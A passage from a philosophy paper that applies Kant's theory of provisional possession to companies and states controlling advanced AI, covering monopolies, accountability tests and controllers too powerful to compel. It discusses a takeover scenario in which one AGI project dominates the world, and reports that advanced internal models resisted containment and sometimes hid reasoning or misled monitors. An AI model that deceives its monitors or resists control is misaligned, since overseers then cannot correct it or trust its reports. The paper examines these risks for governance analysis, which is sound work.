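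The other rule is a duty to act towards others so that usable things can come to belong to someone (6:252). Kant returns to it just before he introduces provisional possession, writing that anyone who acts on a maxim that makes it impossible for me to have an object of my choice as mine wrongs me (6:256). He later argues that one competitor may not stop another from taking a piece of land in order to keep it free for ever, because the one who stops the other must himself stand on some nearby land, and someone could have stopped him there in the same way. Two neighbouring states may leave a strip of land unused to keep themselves apart, but that strip then belongs to both of them in common (6:265–266).

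### Seeking a monopoly

A company that has a monopoly on advanced AI only because its rivals have fallen behind does not violate the duty at 6:252, since it has stopped nobody. The harder case is a company with a policy that nobody else shall ever have such a system, which sabotages others' training runs or buys chips it doesn't use so that rivals can't get them.

Kant's argument about the blocked land seems to count against this policy, because the company could build its own system only if nobody else stopped it in the same way. But the company can reply that Kant's competitor wants the land to stay free, whereas it proposes that whoever builds advanced AI first may stop everyone else. That rule applies to everybody and still lets someone have the system. Kant likewise doesn't object that Anna's claim to a meadow prevents Bert from having it.

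Anna excludes Bert from one meadow and leaves him free to look for another, while the company excludes everyone from a whole kind of thing, including systems that nobody has built yet. Even this might not violate the common-law condition on a strict reading of 6:252, which concerns external things in general, because people without advanced AI can still own houses and farms. The strict reading becomes less convincing the more powerful the system is. A monopoly on translation software would not threaten other people's property. But if a system let its controller break into any network and overpower any army, other people would keep their houses and farms only as long as the controller let them, which comes close to making acquisition impossible in general. So whether the policy violates the condition depends partly on what the system can do. This is an inference from Kant, who never discusses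 monopolies of this kind in connection with provisional possession.

The controller might say it wants to keep the technology from everyone because it is dangerous. Kant's example of two neighbours who jointly leave a strip of land unused suggests a rightful way to do this. Developers and states could similarly agree to leave a dangerous capability unbuilt. A controller that builds the capability itself and keeps everyone else from it is doing something different.

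### Readiness as conduct

The readiness condition depends on the meaning of *bereit*, "ready", in Kant's remark that someone who is ready for a civil condition may resist people who are unwilling to submit to it (6:257). In the older English translation, the individual is "naturally prepared" for that condition, which makes readiness sound like a natural trait. But if everyone were ready by nature, readiness could not give the holder an advantage over his opponents, and Kant says that it does. The same problem arises if a claim prepares for a civil condition just by creating a dispute for a future court to decide. Both Anna's and Bert's claims do that, even if Bert would never go to court. Readiness must therefore depend on how the claimant behaves.

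A ready claimant accepts public settlement of a dispute when someone offers it, and a refusing claimant does not. When Anna comes back in September and finds Bert's hay on the meadow, this requires the following of her:

1. Before she uses any force, she must invite Bert to put the dispute to a public authority.
2. If Bert makes the offer, she must accept it, even if she expects to lose.
3. If Bert declines, she may keep him off the meadow.
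4. If he later changes his mind, she must stop. If she carries on, she becomes a refusing claimant herself and loses her provisional claim.

She does not have to search the neighbouring valleys for people to found a state with. Until there is a dispute, others can presume that she is willing.

This is clear enough where a court exists, but Anna and Bert don't have one, so she can only offer to help set one up. She could ask a respected neighbour to decide, which would show some willingness, but the neighbour's decision would not bind someone who arrives next year. Kant does not say how much effort the offer must involve. A reasonable minimum is that Anna accept, and help to establish, an institution whose decisions she cannot overrule.

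AI controllers are in a similar position, since no institution has authority over everyone they affect. A parliament or regulator can offer a controller settlement for only some of those people. A controller that turns down one such offer has not thereby refused to enter a civil condition. But if it turned down every offer while waiting for a perfect world authority, it would be hard to say in what sense it was ready to enter one.

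Vujeva would make the readiness condition less important. He gives another reason why Anna may defend her claim by force. Innate freedom indirectly requires property, so she would be in the right even if everybody stayed in the state of nature. But Bert can say the same about his own claim. If both refuse a court, the general need for property does not favour either.

### Attitudes and outward acts

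Right concerns outward conduct and not motives, so it may seem odd that a right should depend on being willing. Kant gives the example of a creditor, whose right to payment means that he may use outward compulsion to get the money, not that he may make the debtor feel obliged to pay (6:232). By the same standard, Anna's feelings about courts should not matter.

Anna's deeper motives don't matter as long as she goes to court. She is a ready claimant even if she accepts the court only because she expects to win, or because her neighbours would otherwise shun her. If she turns it down, she is a refusing claimant, even if she does so out of sincere concern for the grass. Kant does allow some facts about the mind to matter in questions of right, since he distinguishes deliberate wrongs from careless ones (6:224). But judges usually infer such facts from what people did, and they can infer readiness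 the same way.

A controller's good intentions therefore do not count as readiness. Kant similarly argues that possessors in general have an advantage because their holding fits with the postulate that external things can belong to someone, not because they are presumed to be honest people who need not prove their title (6:257). Being trusted by everyone does not add to a company's advantage. A useful test is whether an act removes the controller's power to make a decision. Giving away medicines, publishing safety research and delaying a risky product may all be admirable, but they leave the controller able to decide everything it could decide before.

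Under this condition, Anna loses her claim if she refuses to join a state and obey its courts. A Lockean farmer who refuses may be imprudent, but he still owns his field because he has mixed his labour with the soil. A follower of Locke might object that the condition does not distinguish the two claimants, since the farmer may be willing to join and obey. He and Anna would then behave alike for years, and no observer could tell them apart, but only her claim would depend on that willingness.

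The difference also matters when a court changes what they have, for example by turning the land into a common pasture. The farmer may think he has a grievance even if he obeys, but Anna cannot, because what she held was always subject to the court's decision. A company that welcomes regulation as long as it protects what the company built is closer to the farmer. This is a reason to pay most attention to what controllers do when an outside decision would take something away from them.

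### A checklist for controllers

Kant's condition is general, and applying it to AI requires some more specific tests. These four are inferences from what a ready claimant has to do:

- The controller accepts binding rules, meaning rules that it cannot drop when they become inconvenient.
- It opens its records to outside judges, because nobody can settle a dispute fairly on evidence that one party has selected.
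- It keeps the system transferable, since an authority that could not take the system away could only confirm what the controller already has.
- It does not shape the future authority to suit itself. If one party wrote the court's rules and chose its judges, the other party would still be subject to a unilateral will.

A controller can meet these conditions to different degrees, and they apply to a state that controls advanced AI as much as to a company. They don't cover whether anyone should believe a controller that has become too strong to compel.

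### Accepting binding rules

Voluntary restraint is the clearest case of good intentions without readiness. The question in *USA*, a written question and answer in the British Parliament (Reed and Elmore, 2026), mentions Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds. Anthropic can end its own pause whenever it likes, but it could not end a halt that the government had ordered. Accepting the government's power to order one would therefore be evidence of readiness, which the pause is not.

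The outside auditors promised under the White House accord fall somewhere in between, because they can embarrass a company that can still dismiss them.

A company's support for legislation is better evidence, because a statute would bind the company even after it changed its mind. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

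The bill would let a court decide against the company, as readiness requires. But it would let the government act only when a catastrophe was imminent, and the company would make nearly all the decisions before that point. A company can prefer the weaker of two bills without being a refusing claimant, just as Anna can argue for a rule that favours people who graze sheep. She would become a refusing claimant if she lost the argument and then ignored the rule that was adopted. So the bill is evidence that Anthropic would accept public settlement of a narrow range of questions, at least within the United States.

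Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in early December, when he published an essay with five principles for AI safety legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Anthropic says it has begun to take voluntary steps towards these principles. The steps do not bind the company, but asking for a law may be the most it can do, since it cannot pass one itself.

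Governments propose rules for companies more often than for themselves. Answering the question about the pause, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that the British prime minister had called for international agreement around four "guardrails" for AI and would put AI safety at the top of the agenda during Britain's G20 presidency. This call invites a public settlement, which a claimant that is ready for one owes its opponents. Britain would give stronger evidence of that readiness if it also offered to let an outside body judge its government's use of AI. The United States and China did less than Britain in their dispute over distillation, where each kept the decision for itself.

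### Opening the records

The most detailed example of outside access is an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic announced in October that it would give METR's team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It wants evaluators to see that information instead, and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

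According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up.

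METR's access led to conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. In August the company had published a report on the risks of its models, and METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the public version put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Letting an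 outsider publish such conclusions is better evidence of readiness than inviting one who could only have confirmed the company's account.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. But METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment about what the evidence meant, as well as on its honesty.

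Keeping secrets from rivals does not by itself violate either condition. Courts regularly hear evidence about trade secrets behind closed doors. But in court the judge decides what stays secret, while here the party under examination decided. METR also has no power to order anything, and that party gave it access, so its role is more like an expert witness's than a judge's.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the whole report. On 4 December Anthropic refused to give it the unredacted version or the missing information. Writing for Anthropic, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He grants that there is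 a case for not publishing the material, but argues that the company could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's second request is the better test of readiness. Anthropic says it worries that publishing the report would help competitors, and a confidential copy would remove much of that worry, though it could still leak. Handing over the report would be stronger evidence of readiness than any of the company's statements about accountability. A second refusal would show that, outside METR, Anthropic wanted to keep deciding for itself which public bodies may check its claims. It would not show that the company rejects all public settlement, because the committee is not a court for the whole world, or even for Anthropic's dispute with any particular rival.

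There is less evidence about other labs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions for a hearing on 13 October, including whether the companies would accept mandatory safety testing and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. These questions would help show whether a company is ready, but the invitation is evidence only about the committee. OpenAI's public confirmation that its models had broken into Hugging Face is more informative and counts in the company's favour, but a controller that tells the public when and how it chooses has not given an outside judge access to its records.

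Governments ask for access more readily than they give it. Elmore told Parliament that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before companies deploy them, so cooperating developers let a public body see something they could have hidden. A state with a powerful military system would have to offer comparable access to other states. That is harder, for the reason Vaynman and Volpe give about inspections, but the test still applies. The state would need to propose some other way for outsiders to check its claims.

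### Keeping the system transferable

Audits and reporting rules leave an AI system with its controller, but a ready claimant must also be able to give up the thing in dispute. If the court gives the meadow to Bert, Anna can leave it in an afternoon. A controller may be unable to hand over a working AI system even if it wants to, because the weights are not much use without the software, the security keys and people who know how the system behaves.

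A controller could prepare for a transfer by keeping records good enough for another operator to run the system, and by leaving copies of whatever that operator would need with someone outside its control. It would make transfer harder if it trained the system to obey only its present managers, or to resist anyone who tried to change the system's aims. Its control would then be incompatible with a future authority, even if it said it would welcome one. A government that kept the existence of its best system secret would fail the same test, because a future authority could not award the system to others without knowing it existed.

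Releasing the weights for anyone to download does not meet this requirement, because no later authority could take back all the copies or decide who may have one. The developer would have settled that question for everyone on its own. There may be good reasons to release a model openly, especially a weak one, but a developer can't justify the release as readiness to let a public authority decide.

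### Influencing the future authority

Anna may argue for a court with particular rules. A claimant who stayed silent about how a public authority should work would be doing less than her part in founding it. A company may likewise draft a bill, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic's bill is open to objection because members of Congress read it before the people it would affect could, and because some of its provisions would have weakened other people's power to judge the company. The Next Web reports that evaluators would have needed no licence, which would make it easier for a company to find a lenient one, and that the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was too imprecise and that it would rewrite it. Changing a draft after criticism is some evidence of readiness, though the company did so only after someone else had made the draft public.

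Hiring can also give a controller influence over public bodies. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter to the minister for AI from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. It concerns Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah calls this a clear conflict of interest and asks what would prevent him from passing on commercially valuable information. The appointment did not give Anthropic a judge in its own case, because ARIA is not a court or a regulator. But someone who helps to spend public money on AI research should not also work for a company that could gain from it, and a ready claimant would have asked him to choose between the two roles. The government shares the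 responsibility if it agreed to the arrangement.

States have more ways than companies to design an authority in their own favour, because they write the treaties and host the meetings. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. It may put a draft up for discussion, just as Anna may propose her preferred rules for the meadow. It would be different if Britain and a few allies adopted the standards among themselves and then treated every country that had no part in writing them as a refusing claimant.

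## Controllers too powerful for any public authority to compel

Suppose a court opens in Anna's valley and awards the meadow to Bert. Anna accepts the verdict and moves her sheep out the same afternoon. But by then she has hired every armed man for fifty miles around, so nobody could have moved her if she had decided to stay. She has done everything that readiness seems to require, yet Bert has the meadow only because she chose to leave, and he would lose it if she changed her mind.

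Advanced AI could make its controller too powerful for anyone to compel. The controller might obey every ruling, open its records and keep the system ready to hand over, and still be stronger than any institution that could rule against it. It would then be hard to say in what sense any rule bound the controller, since it could stop complying whenever it liked.

### Why good conduct is not enough

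Kant treats power as essential to public authority. The will that can assure people of what is theirs must be powerful as well as common (6:256), and the power that gives a claimant their due must be external to that claimant (6:312). A controller that voluntarily carries out judgments against itself does not meet the second requirement, because the enforcing power is its own. Kant also ties right to coercive public laws that secure each person against attack by others in *Theory and Practice* (1793; 8:289).

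Bert does not have to wait and see how Anna behaves, either. Kant asks why anyone should have to suffer a loss before taking precautions (6:307). *Three Defects in the State of Nature* gives the example of a man with guard dogs and weapons who can take an unarmed neighbour's belongings. The neighbour may be wise to give in, but what he keeps then depends on the other man's strength.

People of similar strength need assurance from each other. A controller stronger than everyone else could protect its possessions without a court, while other people could not protect theirs from it. It would still have a duty to enter a civil condition, because Kant doesn't derive that duty from fear. But it would lack the self-interested motive that usually helps people fulfill it.

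Kant holds in *On Perpetual Peace* that an end to fighting does not guarantee peace, and that neighbours can give each other that guarantee only under law (8:349). He also thinks standing armies threaten other states even when idle, because they always look ready for war. A state that hoards money has a similar effect, although he notes that the amount may be hard for others to discover. Similarly, a controller could deprive others of assurance by having a capability it has never used and perhaps never disclosed.

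### How one project could outgrow everyone else

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from January, explains how a controller might become this strong. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The argument has three steps:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide what the system will obey. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve any change to the system's written principles.
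2. AGI then speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
3. Unless others act quickly, the project's lead lets it dominate them. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a similar system.

The project would become a de facto world government. It might give power back, for example by handing the weights to political leaders, but Forethought points out that this would be the project's own choice. Anna had the same choice when the court ruled against her.

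The argument assumes that people can make such a system obey them. It also depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how far the project can manage without outsiders. Forethought claims only that nobody can yet rule out very fast, sustained and concentrated progress, and it describes the note as work in progress.

Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a government to become too powerful to compel, because the company's government starts with much more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model weights. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer outside adversaries.

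Current evidence supports the assumption of speed better than that of concentration. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, though Forethought's scenario requires much more than a doubling. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, neither rival obviously has a lead that the other can't close, even if both are pulling ahead of everyone else.

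More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even when this is costly.

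A company may have ordinary reasons to use unreleased models internally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff heavily used a model it had no plans to release, and described the model as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. But the more capability a company keeps internal, the less outsiders know about how far ahead it is. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and outsiders learned what that model could do because the company showed them. A parliament that doesn't know what capabilities a company has cannot tell whether it could still compel the company to do anything.

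Mills's sources also said that the strongest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. This undermines a controller's readiness in another way, because a court can order a company to shut down its system, but the ruling has no effect unless the system shuts down when the company gives the command.

### Every master needs a master

Kant discusses a version of this problem in his 1784 essay on universal history. He argues that people misuse their freedom towards one another, so they need a master who can break their stubborn will and make them obey a universally valid will (8:23). But the master also has to be a human being, and so needs a master too. Kant thinks people can only approach a solution. They would need correct concepts of a possible constitution, long experience and the good will to accept it.

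Making an AI the master Kant was looking for might avoid human selfishness, but somebody would still have to choose the AI's aims, and by Kant's reasoning that person would need a master too. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers giving a superintelligent AI a limited governing role and tests the idea against six conditions, including legitimacy and accountability. The proposal fails structurally on four of them. Rost thinks better institutions could fix two of these failures, but not people's inability to follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its decisions.

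Kant seems to accept that someone must be exempt from compulsion. Slenzok and Trzcionka quote a passage in which he writes that the head of state alone may coerce others without being subject to coercion himself (8:291). A controller could therefore ask why it matters that nobody can compel it, if every state already has a head whom nobody may compel.

Kant is discussing who has the right to coerce the head of state, not who has the power to. Kings can be overpowered because they depend on soldiers and tax collectors, and the French had beheaded theirs a few months before Kant published this passage in 1793. A controller of advanced AI could be in the opposite position, where others have the right to make it enter a common legal order but lack the power. Kant did not expect the powerful to submit out of goodwill. He writes in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that someone who once has power in his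 hands will not let the people prescribe laws to him (8:371).

### Founding an authority without authority

Someone would have to create the authority that is supposed to compel the controller. Christmas (2025), in *Property, Authority, and Unavoidable Unilateralism*, argues that Kantians face the same difficulty here that they find in Locke's account of property. A united will can't act until it has an institution to act through, so someone has to take the first steps alone. Christmas concludes that these steps must be permissible, because people could not reach a rightful condition without them.

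Christmas's argument permits only the earliest steps without authorisation. Anna may nail up a notice inviting everyone to a meeting about a court, but she may not appoint herself judge just because nobody else had put up a notice. The same limit applies to a controller, which might argue that if someone has to begin without authorisation, the most powerful party should do so because it is the most likely to succeed.

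Slenzok and Trzcionka think the problem continues after the founding, because legislators can change other people's rights whenever they like, so public law remains the will of some people imposed on the rest. Slenzok and Trzcionka prefer rules that develop gradually through private contracts and through arbitrators whom both sides choose. Christmas (2021), in *Against Kantian Statism*, had already argued that social conventions can settle who owns what without a state, and that the problems of unilateral choice and assurance depend on the problem of settling ownership. Slenzok and Trzcionka compare such conventions to driving on the right. Neither side of the road is better in itself, but once a convention exists, people may punish someone who keeps driving on the left.

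Most drivers keep to their side of the road partly because they would be hurt in a collision. Someone in a tank would not be hurt and could drive anywhere. Similarly, even if everyone agreed which data centres belong to whom, a controller that nobody could resist could still take them. So agreement about the rules does not provide assurance when one party is much stronger than the rest. Slenzok and Trzcionka hold only that people have a prima facie duty to stay out of the state, and they allow that the state might be preferable if conventions could not be enforced. A world with an overwhelmingly powerful controller looks like such a case.

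A Kantian can also reply that the founders do not invent the obligation to have a common authority. *The Postulate of Public Right* emphasises that Kant treats entering a civil condition as a postulate of practical reason. Founders who make everyone, including themselves, answer to a common institution are therefore enforcing a duty that each person already has. This justifies having some institution, but the founders still choose its rules and its first officials. The best remedy is an institution that can later change those choices against the founders' wishes, but a founder whom nobody can compel can prevent such changes.

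### Whether a controller could hold a public office

Kantians answer the complaint about legislators by distinguishing an office from the person who holds it. A judge who fines Bert does something no private person may do, because she uses a power that everyone has conferred. The office also limits her, so she may fine Bert for breaking the law but not for being rude to her brother.

A controller could try to turn itself into an office of this kind by writing a charter, calling its board a council and promising to act for humanity. But Kant calls a government despotic if it arbitrarily carries out laws it has given itself, because the ruler then treats the public will as a private one (8:352). A controller that wrote its own charter, interpreted it and ran the system would fit that description, even if the charter was good.

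Kant allows that a monarch can come close to the spirit of representative government, and he mentions that Frederick II of Prussia at least called himself the highest servant of the state. He even thinks that gradual reform is easier when few people hold power. Frederick, however, inherited an office in a state that already had laws and courts. A controller who hopes to follow his example has no such office towards the foreigners its system affects.

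Frederick also had to govern through other people. An office binds its holder largely because others can refuse to go along. A general is far stronger than a judge, but he can defy her only if his soldiers follow him. If an AI system ran the weapons, the networks and the payments, and obeyed only the controller, there would be no soldiers or clerks who might refuse. The controller could hold a real public office only if the system instead obeyed whoever lawfully held that office, and disobeyed the holder's orders when a court ruled them unlawful.

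### Submitting before the gap opens

The simplest remedy is for the controller to submit while others can still enforce the submission. If Anna lets the court take over her armed men before it hears the case, her strength becomes the court's. Similarly, a company could give an outside body the power to change the system's instructions and shut down the company's data centres. A promise to do this later is worth much less, because by then the company might be free to break it.

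The requirement to hold a thing in preparation for a civil condition seems to rule out a company knowingly passing up its last chance to come under an effective authority. Because nobody can be sure when that last chance is, a company with a growing lead should submit earlier than looks necessary.

A company that submitted to its own government would solve only part of the problem. Forethought expects that if a company were about to build AGI first, its government would step in anyway, probably in haste and without other countries. The government could then compel the company, but the system would belong to a state that other states might be unable to compel. A government that takes over such a project would therefore also have to submit early to a wider authority.

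### Dividing control

Another remedy is to prevent any one party from holding all the power. Forethought favours a project run by several governments, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating large numbers of digital citizens. The shares would reflect countries' sizes, so that small countries would not have disproportionate power.

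Forethought would limit the project to democracies. It doubts that the United States would accept government by the whole world, and it thinks that including the remaining countries would add little representation. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

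For Kant, a coalition is still a partial group even if it represents 800 million people. Dividing control protects the members from one another, but by Forethought's own reasoning it also makes the coalition harder for outsiders to resist. Forethought answers that the project should give outsiders major benefits and credible reassurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Outsiders can welcome the benefits, but it is hard to see what would make the reassurances credible if the coalition is strong enough to ignore outsiders.

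Dividing control would help more if outsiders held some of it. For example, changing the system's aims could require several separate keys, some of them held by countries outside the coalition. The key holders might deadlock or collude, and they would not amount to a united will. But no single party could use the whole system to prevent a common authority from forming.

### Verification from outside

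Outsiders also need to know whether they still have the power they think they have. Kant's first condition for peace is that a treaty must not contain a secret reservation that could lead to a future war, since such a treaty would be only a truce (8:343). The equivalent in an AI system would be a hidden instruction to obey the old managers in a crisis, whatever they had signed, and inspectors would have to be able to find it.

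Oversight becomes harder as the system becomes more capable. Rost argues that checks on power that normally work separately begin to fail together, because they all rely on people understanding what they oversee. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Inspectors might need their own AI systems, preferably not supplied by the company they are inspecting.

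Rost also requires that using an override take no more capability than the overriding body has. This favours crude methods. Officials don't have to understand a model to count the chips it runs on or cut off its electricity, provided that the model cannot stop them. However, inspection alone doesn't compel the controller to do anything. Its main use is to warn others that they are losing the ability to compel the controller, and the warning helps only if it comes in time for them to act.

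### When the claim lapses

Kant requires provisional possession to accord with the possibility of a civil condition (6:257), but a person can have a provisional claim before any court exists to compel her. A controller's claim can therefore stand even if nobody can match its power today, as long as others could still build an authority able to overrule it and the controller does its part to help them.

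A controller's provisional claim weakens as the prospect of a public authority able to compel it becomes more remote. Its promises give others less assurance, so it has to do more to show that it is ready to submit to such an authority, such as giving up keys or letting outsiders control the electricity supply. If it becomes so strong that no authority could ever overrule it without its consent, and it keeps that strength, its claim lapses even if it is sincere and obeys every ruling, because its possession no longer accords with the possibility of a civil condition. This is an inference from Kant, who assumed that enough people together could always overpower any one person.

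This result fits Hasan's reading. On Vujeva's reading, the claim might still hold after the prospect of a common authority is gone, but a controller that ensures no one can compel it would still fail in its duty to enter a civil condition with everyone else.

The controller could recover its claim by giving up enough power that others could overrule it. It might reasonably fear that if it let go too quickly, someone worse would take over. That could give it a good reason, and perhaps even a duty, to hold on for a while. But it would not oblige anyone else to respect the controller's hold on the system in the meantime.

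## What a provisional controller may do to rivals and outsiders

Kant's account gives three permissions to a controller that acquired its machines properly, accepts public settlement of disputes about them, and is still weak enough for others to build an authority that could overrule it. It may keep and use the machines, resist people who refuse public settlement and try to take them, and press those it is in conflict with into a civil condition. These permissions have different requirements, so a company may be allowed to run its system but have no right to press others into a civil condition.

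### Keeping, resisting and compelling

Kant lets a provisional possessor exclude others for now because a usable thing would otherwise be useless in practice (6:257). Anna may therefore graze and mow the meadow while she waits for a court, and a company may run its system, sell access to it and turn customers away. But Anna holds the meadow so that a court can later decide who owns it, which means she shouldn't sell the topsoil in the meantime. A rough equivalent for AI would be using the system to do something irreversible that a later authority would obviously want a say in, such as releasing an engineered organism that wipes out every mosquito. Kant doesn't discuss such uses, so this limit is an inference from the purpose of the permission.

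Kant lets a possessor resist only people who are unwilling to enter a civil condition and who also want to interfere with what she now possesses (6:257). If Bert refuses every court but mows only his own field, Anna has nothing to resist. Likewise, a rival lab that rejects all regulation but trains its model on its own chips does not interfere with anything the controller holds. Kant's permission lets the controller lock intruders out of its network and take back a stolen server, but not attack the rival's data centre.

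The permission to compel goes further, because Anna may put pressure on Bert even while he is leaving the meadow alone. Kant says that if people can have external things at all, they must also be allowed to make anyone who disputes a thing with them enter a civil constitution "along with" them (6:256). Anna may force Bert to go before a judge only if she submits to the same judge, and she may not make him sign her own map of the boundary. Likewise, a controller may not force its safety rules on a rival while staying free to change those rules itself. Kant doesn't say how much force the permission covers.

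Kant is more cautious about states. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he writes that states already have a rightful constitution internally, so others no longer have a right to force them under a wider one (8:355–356). Yet he also allows a people, like an individual, to require a neighbour in the state of nature to join a common legal order or move away (8:349). One way to reconcile these passages is that a state may insist on dealing with another under common law, and refuse trade or friendship until the other agrees, but may not conquer it to bring this about. A company faces a similar limit abroad, since forcing a foreign lab into a new legal order would also override the state that already governs it.

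All this lasts only until others are willing to establish a civil condition (6:267). Kant says "willing", so Anna's advantage ends when Bert agrees to a court, which may be years before any court sits. She doesn't have to give him the meadow then, because agreeing to a court doesn't make it his. Bert hasn't agreed if he praises courts but keeps carting away the hay. A rival that agrees only because it is about to lose has still agreed, so the controller may not carry on for another month to improve its position or punish the delay.

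### A refusing rival, a ready rival and people without AI

Suppose a controller and a foreign rival have each paid a different dealer for the same ten thousand advanced chips, which are in the controller's data centre. No court has authority over both companies, and each sincerely believes that its dealer had the right to sell.

If the rival rejects every proposed panel and its hackers try to take over the chips, the controller may shut the hackers out. It may also stop doing business with the rival and ask others to do the same until the rival accepts a common judge. It must not seize other chips that undoubtedly belong to the rival, and it must keep its own settlement offer open.

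Kant says little about the case where the rival is equally ready and proposes a panel with the power to award the chips to either side. He leaves open who may use the chips in the meantime, just as he does with the meadow. The wait matters more for chips than for hay, because chips lose their value quickly as better ones appear, and a year of training could put the controller far ahead. Letting the controller run them might therefore settle most of what matters before the panel meets.

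Kant explains that possession lets the holder exclude people who refuse a public condition. This rival does not refuse one, so the controller cannot justify excluding it by quoting the maxim Kant endorses, that those in possession are fortunate (6:257). It would be better for the panel to decide first who uses the chips in the meantime. It could divide the computing time, order the machines switched off, or let the controller run them and pay for the use if it loses. National courts make interim orders like these, but Kant doesn't mention them. If the two companies cannot agree even on who should make such an order, he offers no further rule.

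People who build no AI but live with its effects are in a different position from both rivals. Suppose a country has no AI lab, and the controller's system puts half its accountants out of work and floods its courts with machine-written lawsuits. The country neither claims the chips nor tries to take them, so the controller has nothing to resist and no dispute over a thing that could give it permission to compel the country. The country may also decline to use the system or host a data centre, because refusing a product or a visitor is different from refusing a common judge. According to Khurana's review of the 2014 essay collection *Kant and Colonialism*, Kant praised China and Japan for restricting their European visitors (8:359).

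The country can, however, press the controller to enter a civil condition with it, because it cannot avoid the controller's effects (6:307). The country may have little leverage, but a controller that ignored its offer of a common institution because the country had no chips would be a refusing claimant, just as if it had ignored a powerful rival.

| The controller faces | It may | It may not | Support in Kant |
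|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that refuses settlement and interferes | Keep using its machines, shut the rival out, press it to accept a common judge | Seize the rival's other machines, or continue once the rival accepts | Fairly clear for individuals (6:256–257, 6:267), less clear for states (8:355–356) |
| An equally ready rival | Argue its case, and use the thing on interim terms that both accept | Exclude the rival by force | Kant says little, and leaves interim use open |
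| People who build no AI but feel its effects | Offer them access and agreements | Treat a refusal of its product as a refusal of law, or force its rules on them | An inference from 6:307 and 8:358–359 |

### Withholding weights and blocking development

Withholding a model's weights is the easiest policy to justify, because a controller that keeps its own copies private imposes no new duty on anyone. Even a rival ready to submit to a common authority can only ask that authority to order access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states help developers keep dangerous weights from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Better locks and more careful hiring need no justification beyond the controller's right to its machines.

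Another proposal is to control who gets advanced chips, much as states control enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each sale, and buyers would have to report every resale. Updated firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could let a chip detect that it had crossed a border without authorisation and disable itself.

A country that refuses to sell its own chips only disappoints the buyer. If it sells them on condition that the buyer won't resell them, the buyer is bound by a promise. Selling chips that disable themselves is harder to defend. Someone abroad may have bought one honestly from a reseller, and the firmware would then disable a chip in that person's possession because somebody else broke a promise. If that person is willing to have the matter settled publicly, the seller has no provisional right to settle it by disabling the chip remotely.

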